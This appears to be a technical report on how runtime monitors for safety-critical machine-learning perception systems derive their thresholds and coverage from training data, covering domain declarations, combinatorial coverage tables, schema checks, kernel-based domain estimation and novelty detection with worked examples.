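# Deriving runtime monitor thresholds and coverage from what the training data contained

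## Runtime monitors and their dependence on training data

A runtime monitor is a component that checks the inputs, internal states or outputs of a deployed machine-learning model and raises an alarm, or rejects the case, when the system should not rely on the model. Engineers fit monitors to models whose mistakes can hurt people, such as a car's pedestrian detector or the vision system that finds the runway for a landing aircraft. Many monitors measure how far each new input departs from a summary of the model's training data and raise the alarm when the departure exceeds a set limit. The appropriate limit and the failures such a monitor can catch therefore depend on what the training data contained and how well its contents were documented.

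### Why a trained model needs a monitor

Ordinary safety monitors start from a written requirement. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a factory robot that must not collide with a person. Engineers turn this requirement into a measurable check that compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle its laser detects. A small, simple program can run this check continuously.

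A pedestrian detector that works from camera images has no such specification, because nobody can write down in pixel values what a pedestrian looks like. Developers instead supply labelled examples and train a model to fit them. These examples take the place of the specification, but they specify very little about the correct output for inputs unlike them.

Ferreira and colleagues add three more difficulties. Engineers cannot easily trace how a neural network reached its answer. There are too many possible images for any test programme to cover all the conditions the system is meant to handle. And networks are often confident when they are wrong. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) show this overconfidence in a small experiment in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, then fed them 10,000 pictures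 of clothing. For about 4,000 of the pictures, the classifier gave some digit a probability above 0.95.

Test images usually come from the same collection as the training images, so a high score before release is good evidence of how the model will perform on similar images but only weak evidence of how it will perform on other inputs.

A runtime monitor for perception cannot check each answer as it arrives because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, the truth is unavailable at run time. For example, the system has no record of whether someone is standing in the road and uses the camera to find out. The monitor has to rely on indirect signs of error, such as a conflicting reading from a second sensor, an object that vanishes between one video frame and the next, or an odd pattern of activity inside the network. An input's difference from the training data is another indirect sign, but it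 is only a reason for caution.

### A camera system trained mostly by day

Suppose a company trains a pedestrian detector on 100,000 street images, 97,000 taken in daytime and 3,000 at night. The rest of this section uses these invented figures. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which a vision model is trained on daytime images and then used at night. Contrast and brightness change, but what counts as a pedestrian does not.

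The *training distribution* is the pattern of inputs from which the training data can be regarded as a sample. Here it consists of bright street scenes with an occasional dark one. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input, such as a street in a blizzard, is unlike those the training distribution produces. The border between in-distribution and OOD inputs is vague, and the night images are a borderline case because they make up only 3% of the data.

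The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of declared conditions under which a system is meant to work, for example "city streets, day and night, no snow". Someone has to choose these conditions, and the training images don't determine them. According to Cheng and colleagues, developers of complex systems often specify the ODD only partly and leave the rest implicit in the data they collected. This is risky because the data can differ considerably from the declared domain. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared the training images of a runway-detection dataset with the ODD they had declared for the task and found that only 7,868 of 12,212 images (64%) fell inside it.

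The third boundary is the edge of the *model scope*, the set of inputs on which the model is correct. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) proposes model scope as the proper target for monitors. Nobody can draw this boundary in full, since that would require the right answer for every possible input. The boundary also does not follow the edge of the training data. The detector may cope well with a kind of dusk that its training data lacked and then miss a man in a grey coat at noon. It may even fail on its own training images. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, notes that a training set often contains examples that the trained classifier gets wrong.

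### Two meanings of coverage

Engineers use the word "coverage" for two different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

*Data coverage* is how much of the declared domain, including combinations of conditions, the training data represents. If all 3,000 night images date from dry nights and all the rainy images from daytime, the data contains no rainy nights, but a checklist of individual conditions will still show both night and rain as present. Hodge and colleagues treat training data as an encoding of the system's requirements, and ask that it be complete, relevant, accurate and balanced with respect to the declared domain. These properties are hard to quantify. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten practitioners for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, and one asked, "How much of it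 (the data) should be in darkness?"

The other meaning concerns which of the model's failures the monitor catches. Dario and colleagues measure this with three quantities, each a share of all inputs. Safety gain is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor rejects the input. Residual hazard is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor lets the input through. Availability cost is the share on which the model is right and the monitor rejects the input.

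Suppose a model is wrong on 50 of 1,000 images, and the monitor rejects 30 of those 50 along with 95 of the 950 that the model got right. The monitor has caught 60% of the failures. Safety gain is 0.03 and residual hazard is 0.02, which add up to the model's error rate of 0.05. Availability cost is 0.095. The *false-alarm rate*, the share of acceptable inputs on which the monitor raises an alarm, is slightly higher, at 95 in 950 or 10%, because its denominator excludes the model's errors.

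Good coverage in the first sense does not ensure good coverage in the second. Even if the training set represents every declared condition generously, a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs will still accept the scene with the man in the grey coat, because a noon street scene is familiar. Conversely, a thin training set can make so many inputs unfamiliar that the monitor rejects a large share of them, including those that lead to errors, and the system is seldom available.

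### Three kinds of monitor

Dario and colleagues sort monitors into three kinds, according to which of the three boundaries each one guards.

An ODD monitor checks whether current conditions fall within the declared operating conditions. It usually applies fixed rules to the input or to other sensors, and it runs before the model. If the company had declared its detector for daytime only, a clock and a table of sunset times would be enough. The monitor relies on the declaration and needs no statistics from the training data. Engineers can verify and certify it because its rules are explicit.

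An OOD monitor checks whether an input resembles the training data, which defines what counts as normal. It too runs before the model, and it uses only the input and any accompanying information, such as the vehicle's position.

The remaining kind, the out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor, checks for signs of model error after the model has fully or partly processed the input. It may use the model's confidence, the activity of its internal layers, or the consistency of its answers over time.

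This sorting is stricter than common usage. Much of the research literature uses "OOD detector" for methods that read a network's internal features, but Dario and colleagues put all of those methods in the model-error group, because an odd internal pattern may come from an odd input or from the model mishandling a normal one, and the monitor cannot distinguish these cases. European aviation guidance instead divides monitors by whether they observe the input, the output, or the model's internal representation of the situation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), which describes that division, also uses "out of model scope" more narrowly, for inputs that fail to activate the internal features the model relies on. In this report, "model scope" always refers to correctness.

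Monitors that look for model error often depend on training data as well. The box monitor that Cheng and colleagues describe is a plain example. The developers choose one layer of the network, run the whole data set *D* through it, and record for each neuron *i* the smallest and largest value that occurs, with a small margin δ on either side:

*mᵢ* = min over *x* in *D* of *fᵢ(x)* − δ  and  *Mᵢ* = max over *x* in *D* of *fᵢ(x)* + δ

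where *fᵢ(x)* is the neuron's value on input *x*. At run time the monitor raises an alarm if any neuron falls outside its interval. By construction it never does so on the data that built it, including the examples on which the model was wrong. Dario and colleagues avoid that flaw in their own version by keeping only the values that went with correct detections, and so they need a record of where the model succeeded as well as of what the inputs were.

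### From data record to response

Six stages connect the training set to a car slowing down: data record, reference statistics, score, threshold, alarm and response. Someone makes a decision at each stage, using only what the previous decision left available.

The *data record* comes directly from the training set. Developers decide whether to record which images they included, what they filtered out, and the conditions in each image. If nobody logged the time of day, a later engineer, who may well be on a separate safety team that had no part in the training, can only guess from the pixels how many night scenes there were. Dario and colleagues, for example, included clear daylight and good weather in their declared domain, but the images came without weather or lighting information, so their ODD monitor checked only the aircraft's position and attitude.

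The developers use the record to compute *reference statistics*, the stored summary against which the monitor compares new inputs. They must choose which properties to summarise and in what form. The OOD monitor of Dario and colleagues uses four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and fits a curve to the distribution of each across the training images. Later steps cannot recover information that the summary leaves out. For example, four separate curves cannot show whether any of the dark images were also rainy.

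The next decision is how to use the stored statistics to compute a *novelty score*, which measures how different an input is from the training data. For the camera system, the simplest score would be the share of training images that are brighter than the new one. An ordinary noon scene scores around 0.5 and a very dark street close to 1.

The *alarm threshold* is the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. Developers commonly set it using a *calibration set*, which is data kept out of training, because a model's internal features and confidence can look more regular on examples it has already fitted than on new ones. If the calibration images have the same mix of day and night as the training images, and the developers accept an alarm on 1% of them, the threshold will be about 0.99. But the night scenes are the darkest 3% of the data, so only the darkest third of them score above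 0.99. The other two thirds raise no alarm, even though the detector had very few night examples to learn from. A threshold of 0.97 would flag nearly all the night scenes. The better threshold depends on how often the detector misses people at night and how much harm a miss causes. The record includes brightness figures but neither of these.

The 1% figure also depends on the assumption of *exchangeability*, which means that swapping calibration and deployment cases would not change their joint probability. A fleet that drives half its hours after dark violates this assumption. With the same threshold, the monitor would then raise an alarm on a third of the night images, or about one input in six overall.

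Developers decide whether the alarm sounds after one frame with a score over the threshold or only after several in a row. Requiring several suppresses flickers but delays the alarm. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a camera that delivers ten frames a second. Waiting for five frames takes half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres.

The *response* uses the alarm and, if the monitor supplies it, the reason for the alarm. Hodge and colleagues mention human intervention and safe fallback, followed later by updates to the data and the model. The reason matters because different problems need different remedies. A backup sensor may compensate for a faulty camera, whereas a type of object the model never learned calls for a response that works without a correct answer, as Ferreira and colleagues advise. The choice of response also affects the earlier stages,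 because drivers will tolerate far more false alarms from a dashboard light than from an emergency brake.

A case now before NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, involves several of these links. Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD, relies on cameras alone, and a "degradation detection system" is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust spoils their view and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. The agency has not reached a final finding. In July it asked Tesla for more evidence in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). For two versions of the visibility failsafe, the letter requests the sizes of the failsafe's own training, validation and test sets, as distinct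 from the driving model's, the number of examples showing fog, glare or airborne dust, and the cutoff used. It also requests the confidence threshold behind each driver alert, and the dates of and reasons for any changes to the failsafe's cutoff.

Tesla could answer the request for counts from a good data record, but, as the night images showed, it could not justify a cutoff from that record alone. For any such monitor, the central question is which choices along the chain its developers can derive from the training data and which need other evidence, such as labelled errors, field trials or an analysis of the consequences of a missed alarm.

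## Recording the training data's coverage and checking inputs against it

The most direct way to derive a monitor from training data is to record the conditions under which developers collected the data, and to raise an alarm when the system meets other conditions. Developers turn the declared domain into a list of attributes with allowed values, tag every training example with its value for each attribute, and compare current conditions with the tags. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the difficulty lies in choosing the attributes and measuring them while the system runs.

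### From a declared domain to an attribute table

*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works through these steps for a landing aid that must find the runway in images from a camera in the aircraft's nose. It describes the aircraft's position and attitude during landing with six numbers. The distance to the aiming point on the runway must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles, the vertical path angle between −2.2° and −3.8°, and the lateral path angle between −4° and 4°. Yaw and roll must each be between −10° and 10°, and pitch between −8° and 0°. Any combination of values within these ranges belongs to the declared domain.

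The network receives pixels, so Cappi and colleagues also translate the declared conditions into image properties. Position, attitude and the camera's focal length determine where in the frame the runway can appear and how large it will be. Weather is harder to translate. They suggest contrast and brightness as proxies, but a dirty lens can reduce contrast just as mist can. Dario and colleagues observe that the boundaries engineers set for a whole system do not always match boundaries in the data.

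The declared domain changed during development. An object detector on its own has trouble choosing between parallel runways, so Cappi and colleagues restricted the domain to approaches with one candidate runway, fully visible and with standard threshold stripes. They then narrowed it to clear daylight because Google Earth Studio, which they had chosen to generate training images, could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. They later added Microsoft Flight Simulator, which made this last restriction unnecessary. A monitor built from the clear-daylight dataset would have needed "clear daylight" in its table as a fixed condition. Because every image satisfied that condition, the dataset's statistics would not have drawn attention to it.

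Some attributes are sets rather than ranges. Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues (2024), in *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions*, describe the domain of a camera that watches for intruding drones partly with sets (quadrotor or birotor; urban, suburban or country surroundings) and partly with ranges (a drone between 0.5 and 1 metre across, hours from 6 am to 10 pm). Counting combinations of attributes requires dividing the ranges into sets too. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025), safety standards require good coverage of the domain but leave the cut points to industry-specific standards or, failing those, to expert judgement. The cut points affect the measured coverage. For example, if "night" begins at sunset rather than at the end of twilight, more of the existing images count as night images,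 which fills some of the dataset's gaps without adding data.

The next step is to tag each sample. Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, recommend using explicit attributes that people can interpret, drawn from the declared domain. A simulator can write many of these tags automatically, but real data is harder to tag. Cappi and colleagues took landing videos from YouTube that did not state the distance to the runway, so they used the time left until landing instead, assuming that aircraft land at similar speeds. For street images, a timestamp and a location are enough to look up sunset and weather, but only an annotator can record that a parked van hid half of a pedestrian. If a tag is missing, developers do best to record it as unknown, since a guess may make an empty part of the table look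 filled.

Once the tags exist, developers can check whether the examples fill each range and whether they are spread across it as the declaration requires. Belcaid and colleagues found that their drones had the declared sizes but 70% of them sat in a narrow area at the centre of the image. They corrected this by cropping new images with the drone off-centre. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), which follows European aviation guidance, checks the spread before checking any combinations. New images that correct the spread also change the mix of combinations, so an earlier count of combinations would no longer be accurate.

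### Single values, pairs and full combinations

Suppose the company with the pedestrian detector extends its declared domain to snow and settles on five attributes.

| Attribute | Values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | clear, rain, fog, snow | 4 |
| Road | residential street, main road, junction | 3 |
| Distance to pedestrian | near, middle, far | 3 |
| Light | day, night | 2 |
| View of pedestrian | full, partly blocked | 2 |

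There are 14 single values. A pair joins values of two different attributes, such as night with snow. Weather forms 12 + 12 + 8 + 8 = 40 pairs with the other four attributes, road adds 9 + 6 + 6 = 21 with the remaining three, distance adds 6 + 6 = 12 with the remaining two, and light with view adds 4, for a total of 77 pairs. A full combination fixes all five attributes, and there are 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 full combinations.

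Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, give the general definition. For a dataset *D* and combinations of *t* attributes,

coverage = |*Dₜ*| / |*Uₜ*|

where *Dₜ* is the set of *t*-way combinations that occur in the data and *Uₜ* is the set of all valid ones. "Valid" leaves out combinations that cannot happen, and somebody has to list these.

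Now suppose all the company's night images come from clear nights, while its daytime images include rain, fog and snow. The dataset contains every value of every attribute, so its one-way coverage is 100%. It lacks three pairs: night with rain, with fog and with snow. If it has every other pair, its two-way coverage is 74 out of 77, or 96%. The three missing pairs appear in 54 of the 144 full combinations, so five-way coverage can be no higher than 63%. Because all three figures describe the same images, a coverage percentage means little unless its author states how many attributes were combined.

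Developers usually stop at pairs or triples because the number of full combinations grows exponentially. Twenty attributes with four values each give 3,040 pairs, which is manageable, but about 1.1 trillion full combinations, more than anyone could collect. Software testers have better grounds for stopping early because, as Cody and colleagues recount, interactions among a small number of components cause nearly all failures in conventional software. Trained networks need not follow this pattern. Kuhn, in *Assured Autonomy*, cites a crash in which a camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky, which is a pair of conditions. He also cites a case in which rain, the car's changing angle and the direction of the sun together defeated the sensors. A table of pairs could show every pair in the second case as covered even if the training data had no example of all three conditions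 together.

That each combination appears at least once is also a weak requirement. In the five-attribute example, twelve well-chosen images would contain all 77 pairs, but twelve images are far too few to train a pedestrian detector. A useful record therefore stores how many examples each combination has.

The same bookkeeping can compare two datasets. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, proposed counting the combinations that occur in one and not in the other. For a monitor the relevant figure is the share of combinations in the new data that the training data lacks:

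unseen share = |*Newₜ* \ *Trainₜ*| / |*Newₜ*|

Kuhn uses this measure to explain an odd result in detecting aeroplanes in satellite images. There were 21,151 images from Southern California and 10,849 from Northern California. A model trained on the larger set lost accuracy on the smaller one, but a model trained on the smaller set did equally well on both. Kuhn describes each image with twelve features, each divided into three bins. Of the pairs of feature values in the northern images, 12% never occurred in the southern ones, while only 2% of the southern pairs were missing from the northern set. The model trained on the larger set therefore faced a larger share of unseen pairs when tested on the other region. This is a plausible explanation of one case, found after the fact, and Kuhn lists empirical studies as still to come.

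### Looking up new inputs in the table

To make a monitor from the filled table, developers store the number of training images for each of the 77 pairs as reference statistics. When a new image arrives, the monitor obtains the five current values, forms the ten pairs they contain and looks up the count for each. It raises an alarm if any count is below a set minimum. On a snowy night, it finds no training images that combine night with snow and can report that reason with the alarm, which is a more readable explanation than most monitors give.

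The minimum count is effectively an alarm threshold. If it is set to one, a single picture of a foggy junction in the training data stops all alarms about foggy junctions, while a minimum of 1,000 may keep triggering alarms in conditions the network handles well. The right minimum depends on how many examples the network needed to learn the condition, and the counts alone are not enough to determine that.

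Measuring the five current values is harder. A clock gives the light and a map gives the type of road. Weather requires a sensor, a forecast service or a second trained model, whose own training data may also lack snowy nights. The distance to the pedestrian and the view of them are harder still to measure independently, because on this car they come from the detector that the monitor is supposed to check. If the detector misses the pedestrian, the monitor has neither value and can use only weather, road and light, which form just 26 of the 77 pairs. Annotators working afterwards can label much more than a moving car can measure. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* proposes, as a partial remedy, a monitor that learns to predict from a sequence of observable quantities whether the system is about to leave its operational design domain, though this monitor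 needs its own training examples.

Cody and colleagues tested whether unseen combinations are associated with errors in recognizing handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright images and then showed it digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. They described each image by four attributes: the digit, whether its shape contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its region on a map produced by an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers. An image counted as uncovered if any of its six pairs of attribute values was missing from the upright data.

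The network did much worse on uncovered images. At 45 degrees it was right on 18% of the 1,683 uncovered images and 49% of the 8,317 covered ones. At 15 degrees the figures were 81% and 96%. This answers Li and colleagues' objection that coverage does not track errors on natural inputs. The check would still have been a weak monitor. By these figures, rejecting every uncovered image at 45 degrees would have caught only about a quarter of the network's errors, with a false-alarm rate of about 7%. At 15 degrees it would have caught about 7% of the errors. Most of the errors were on images in which every pair of attributes was familiar. Two of the four attributes, the digit and the closed loop, also depend on the correct answer, which a running system does not have.

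The result also depends heavily on the choice of attributes. When Cody and colleagues left out the autoencoder region, coverage no longer correlated with error, because rotating a digit hardly changes its ink or its loops. They had added the region because they knew they would rotate the digits and needed an attribute that rotation affects. A company deploying a detector does not know which change is coming, and if nobody recorded the attribute that changes, the table will show the same coverage as before.

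Developers can look for some missing attributes in advance. *What Did I Learn?* (2025), which concerns route planners for automated vehicles, describes two measures by de Gelder and colleagues. The first is the share of the declared domain that recorded driving covers. The second is the share of recorded driving that the catalogue of scenario categories covers, and a low value means that the recordings contain situations that fit no category.

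### Schemas inferred from training data

Google built a system of this kind for its own products in the 2010s, mainly for data in rows and columns. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) reports that hundreds of product teams used it to check several petabytes of data a day. Google needed the system because machine-learning software tends to keep running when its inputs are wrong. If the training code scales brightness from 0 to 1 and the deployed code scales it from 0 to 255, the model receives numbers 255 times too large and still returns an answer.

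The system computes statistics for each attribute of the training data and infers a schema from them. The schema lists each attribute's type, whether every example must have a value for it, and which values or ranges are allowed. A developer reviews and corrects the schema. The system then computes the same statistics for each new batch of data and lists every departure from the schema as an anomaly. It would immediately list the brightness error as a range violation.

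A schema check cannot detect a change in how often permitted values occur, so the system also compares distributions. A *skew* check compares training data with the data the deployed model receives, and a *drift* check compares successive batches, such as yesterday's and today's. For an attribute with a fixed list of values, the comparison can be the largest change in any value's share:

*d* = max over values *v* of |*p(v)* − *q(v)*|

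where *p* and *q* are the shares in the two datasets. If 3% of the training images show night and a fleet drives half its hours after dark, *d* is 0.47, far above any sensible limit, and the skew check raises an alarm. The schema check stays silent because "night" is a permitted value. So does the drift check, if the fleet has driven at night since its first day.

These comparisons apply to whole batches, so a skew alarm does not identify which images the model should have refused. They also check one attribute at a time, as the schema does, so the 77 pairs in the example above need a separate record.

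Updating the schema after an alarm can hide a gap in the training data. When TensorFlow (2018), Google's open-source machine-learning project, introduced the public version of the tool, it said developers could respond to an anomaly by fixing an error in the data, or by updating the schema if the anomaly was a natural development, such as a new valid value for a category. Suppose a detector trained without snow meets its first winter, and the check reports an unknown weather value. Snow is valid weather, so a developer adds it to the schema. The alarms stop, but the network still hasn't been trained on any snowy images. The schema now describes the data the company considers legitimate rather than the training data, so nobody can use it to find out what the model was trained on. A company can avoid this by keeping one list of valid values and another of values with enough training examples,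 and updating the second only when it retrains the model.

### Measuring closeness instead of counting cells

A table built with cut points is crude because it separates nearly identical conditions that fall on either side of a cut point and groups very different conditions that fall at opposite ends of the same cell. When the attributes are numbers, developers can instead measure how close the current conditions are to recorded ones.

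Shahbazi and Asudeh (2022), in *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions*, check individual inputs against the training data. Their method finds the *k* training examples nearest to a new case, records the distance to the farthest of them, and ranks that distance against the same distance computed for every training example. In their illustration, with ten training points and *k* = 2, a new case has a distance of 0.286, larger than that of nine of the ten points, which puts it at the 90th percentile. An expert has estimated that about 20% of the data are outliers, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so the boundary between ordinary points and outliers lies at around the 80th percentile. The new case is one standard deviation beyond that boundary, and the method gives it a probability of 0.84 of being an outlier.

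That figure depends a good deal on the expert's estimate. If the estimate had been 5% instead of 20%, with the same margin, the probability would have been 0.31. The ranking comes from the data, but turning a rank into a warning requires the expert's judgement about the data.

Shahbazi and Asudeh add a second quantity, the probability that the case lies in an uncertain neighbourhood, where nearby training examples have different labels. A *strong distrust* score multiplies the two probabilities and is high only when the case is both unusual and in disputed territory. A *weak distrust* score is high when at least one of these holds:

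weak distrust = *Pₒ* + *Pᵤ* − *Pₒ* · *Pᵤ*

When the outlier probability *Pₒ* is 0.84 and the uncertainty *Pᵤ* is 0.1, strong distrust is 0.08 and weak distrust is 0.86. Including *Pᵤ* corrects a weakness of coverage tables, which don't show when a region has many training examples that disagree and so give the model little basis for a prediction. Shahbazi and Asudeh tested several datasets and types of model and found that performance consistently fell as distrust rose.

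Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, go further and use recorded conditions to define the operational design domain itself. Their method is intended for older or very complex systems for which experts cannot write out a full set of conditions. It has four steps.

The method first turns the records into *anchor points*. Each record is a list of numbers, such as altitude difference and speed, and each distinct record becomes one anchor. The method merges records that differ by less than the recording equipment can resolve, because an aircraft that reported the same state a hundred times would otherwise distort the spacing between anchors, which the later steps depend on.

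The second step gives every anchor a zone of influence. For a new condition *x*, the affinity to anchor *i* is

*αᵢ(x)* = exp( −½ Σₖ (*xₖ* − *aᵢₖ*)² / *vᵢₖ* )

where *aᵢₖ* is the anchor's value for attribute *k* and *vᵢₖ* is the squared width of the zone in that direction. Affinity is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The method combines all *N* anchors into one figure:

*α(x)* = 1 − (1 − *α₁(x)*) (1 − *α₂(x)*) … (1 − *α_N(x)*)

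A condition with affinity 0.6 to one anchor, 0.5 to another and nearly 0 to the rest has a total affinity of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Total affinity measures familiarity, so it is high when a novelty score would be low. A condition belongs to the domain if *α(x)* reaches a threshold. Christensen and colleagues set this threshold from held-out records by conformal calibration, which limits how often the monitor rejects conditions like those on record.

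The third step sets the widths from the distances between anchors. Let *m* be the median distance from an anchor to its nearest neighbour, and *dᵢₖ* the gap between anchor *i* and its nearest neighbour along attribute *k*. With the default settings,

*vᵢₖ* = (κ − λ) exp(−*dᵢₖ* / *m*) + λ,  κ = *m*² ln *N*

where λ is a tiny lower limit that keeps the calculation stable. Take 1,000 anchors on a single attribute. An anchor whose neighbour is one median gap away has a width of about 1.6 gaps, enough to bridge the space between them. An anchor whose neighbour is five gaps away has a width of about 0.2. A lone record therefore vouches for very little beyond itself, which is a cautious choice, since it may be a measurement error or a rare event. The same rule causes many rejections where data is thin.

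The fourth step corrects for conditions that developers know are outside the domain. Affinity at each of these excluded points must stay below a fixed limit, which is lower than the membership threshold. The method finds the excluded point with the highest affinity, identifies the anchor that contributes most to it, and shrinks that anchor's zone by a fixed factor. It repeats this until no excluded point exceeds the limit, and Christensen and colleagues prove that it always finishes in a finite number of rounds. The correction holds only at the listed points, so a dangerous region that nobody has listed may remain inside the resulting domain.

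### Results on aircraft collision avoidance

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on versions of a collision-avoidance system for airliners. Its VCAS component handles vertical manoeuvres and its HCAS component handles horizontal ones. Earlier research had defined the operating ranges of both, so the team could compare the domain derived from data with a known one. The records supplied 622,110 anchors for VCAS and 385,925 for HCAS. For each component, the team generated a million test conditions, half spread evenly over slightly enlarged ranges and half close to anchors.

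Precision, the share of accepted conditions that belonged to the known domain, stayed above 0.99 at every threshold. Accepting every test condition would have given 0.79 for VCAS and 0.74 for HCAS, because most of the conditions lay inside the domain. Recall, the share of test conditions inside the domain that the method accepted, was much lower. At the most lenient threshold it was 0.63 for VCAS and 0.66 for HCAS. At the calibrated threshold it fell to 0.59 and 0.46, so the monitor would have rejected more than half of the valid HCAS conditions.

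Christensen and colleagues calibrated the threshold to reject at most 10% of valid new conditions that resemble the records. These results are consistent with that limit because half of the test conditions came from across the declared domain, and the recorded aircraft had never visited large parts of it. A monitor can thus meet its false-alarm target on recorded traffic and still reject much of what the operator was told the system could handle. The low recall here reflects a gap in the data, which a developer can close by recording more flights or declaring a smaller domain. A looser threshold would have barely raised recall for VCAS.

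With 5,000 VCAS anchors instead of 622,110, precision and overall agreement with the known domain stayed within 0.002 of the full result. The smaller set is useful for an in-flight monitor that must compare every new condition with every anchor.

In another VCAS experiment, Christensen and colleagues tested how the method handles a hole in the domain. They defined a forbidden region, where two aircraft are within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most eight seconds from their closest approach, and measured how often each method wrongly accepted held-out points from it. The simplest comparison method, a convex hull, accepted 54.7% of these points. A convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the anchors, so it includes most of a forbidden region surrounded by permitted ones. The kernel method accepted only 4.2% before any correction, because no anchors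 lay in the hole. The rate fell to 0.55% after the researchers supplied the region's recorded points as exclusions.

The fall from 4.2% to 0.55% shows how much the method can reduce a danger that somebody has already identified and sampled. In separate tests on artificial domains, such corrections made the monitor reject at most 5% of the valid held-out points it had previously accepted. Simpler tools can also provide some of the benefit over the hull. On two-dimensional test shapes, ranking points by distance to their nearest neighbours separated inside from outside about as well as the kernel method did. Christensen and colleagues recommend the kernel method because it gives the same answer regardless of the order of the records and lets developers impose exclusions, both of which help when a regulator has to check the result. They do not claim that it detects better than simpler methods.

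The threshold was harder to set when there were more attributes. On an artificial domain with five attributes and 1,000 anchors, a threshold of 0.5 accepted 86% of the points it should have rejected, because small affinities to many anchors added up. Thresholds that worked were very close to 1. The calibrated threshold for VCAS was 0.9923, which would be hard to guess.

A domain derived in this way cannot expose gaps in the training data, because the data defines the domain and therefore fills it. Finding the gaps requires an independent declaration, such as the known ranges that revealed the low recall. The density of records also does not show that a condition is safe. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the domain includes unsafe conditions that occur in the records and excludes safe conditions that do not. Their off-limits region contained 62,192 of the 622,110 recorded VCAS states,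 a tenth, so a monitor built from all the records would have counted two aircraft eight seconds from their closest approach as inside the domain. Excluding the region required people to specify the limits of 300 feet and eight seconds.

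## Novelty detectors that measure distance from the training data

Christensen and colleagues' anchors were aircraft states, each a short list of meaningful numbers. A camera image has perhaps a million pixel values, and comparing two images pixel by pixel reveals little about whether both show a street. Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels changes most of its values without changing anything that matters to a driver. Most novelty detectors for raw inputs therefore convert each input into a shorter list of numbers, its *features*, and measure how far these are from the features of the training data.

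### Input density and leverage

Christopher Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), an early paper on the problem, identifies novel inputs as an important potential source of error in neural networks and gives a quantitative procedure for measuring novelty. Its test case was a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines carrying several fluids at once. Industrial companies were slow to adopt such networks because nobody could show that their outputs would stay reliable in routine use.

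The case for measuring it follows from how networks learn. Training examples come from a joint probability density *p(x, t)* over inputs *x* and correct outputs *t*, which factors into *p(t | x)* · *p(x)*. A network learns to predict *t* from *x*, which concerns only the first factor. As Bishop showed in *Mixture Density Networks* (1994), a network trained to minimise squared error on unlimited data is in effect minimising

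*E* = ½ ∫ [*f(x)* − ⟨*t* | *x*⟩]² *p(x)* d*x*

plus a term that the network cannot influence. Here *f(x)* is the network's output and ⟨*t* | *x*⟩ is the average correct output for that input. The formula weights each mistake by *p(x)*. Where *p(x)* is close to zero, the network can be wildly wrong and *E* will hardly change, so a low training error is no evidence about such inputs. The density of the inputs is therefore worth estimating separately, even though the network does not need it to make predictions.

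A standard estimator places a small Gaussian bump on each of the *n* training inputs and averages them:

*p̂(x)* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (2πσ²)^(−*d*/2) exp(−‖*x* − *xᵢ*‖² / 2σ²)

where *d* is the number of features and σ the width of the bumps. The novelty score is −ln *p̂(x)*. The monitor has to store every training input and compute *n* distances for each new one. With 100,000 training images and ten frames a second, that means a million distances a second. Accuracy is a bigger problem than speed, because the number of examples needed to fill a space grows exponentially with *d*. The estimate works for a few sensor readings and is hopeless for raw pixels.

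Chemists have long used a cheaper measure, the *leverage*, when they predict a property such as toxicity from a compound's molecular descriptors by linear regression. Let *X* be a table with one row for each of *n* training compounds and one column for each of *p* fitted parameters, and let *x* be the row for a new compound. Its leverage is

*h* = *x*ᵀ(*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*x*

The monitor stores only the *p* × *p* matrix (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹. If the linear model is correct and its noise has variance σ², then uncertainty in the fitted parameters gives the prediction a variance of σ²*h*. Leverage is therefore directly related to prediction error, unlike the scores used for neural networks. The average leverage of the training compounds is always *p*/*n*, and the customary warning value is 3*p*/*n*.

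Suppose 20 compounds have an average molecular weight of 300 with a standard deviation of 50, and a chemist fits a straight line, which has two parameters. The warning value is 3 × 2/20 = 0.3. A compound's leverage is 1/20 plus the squared distance of its weight from 300 divided by 47,500, so it exceeds 0.3 for weights below about 191 or above about 409. Everything in this calculation comes from the training data except the factor of three, which is a convention.

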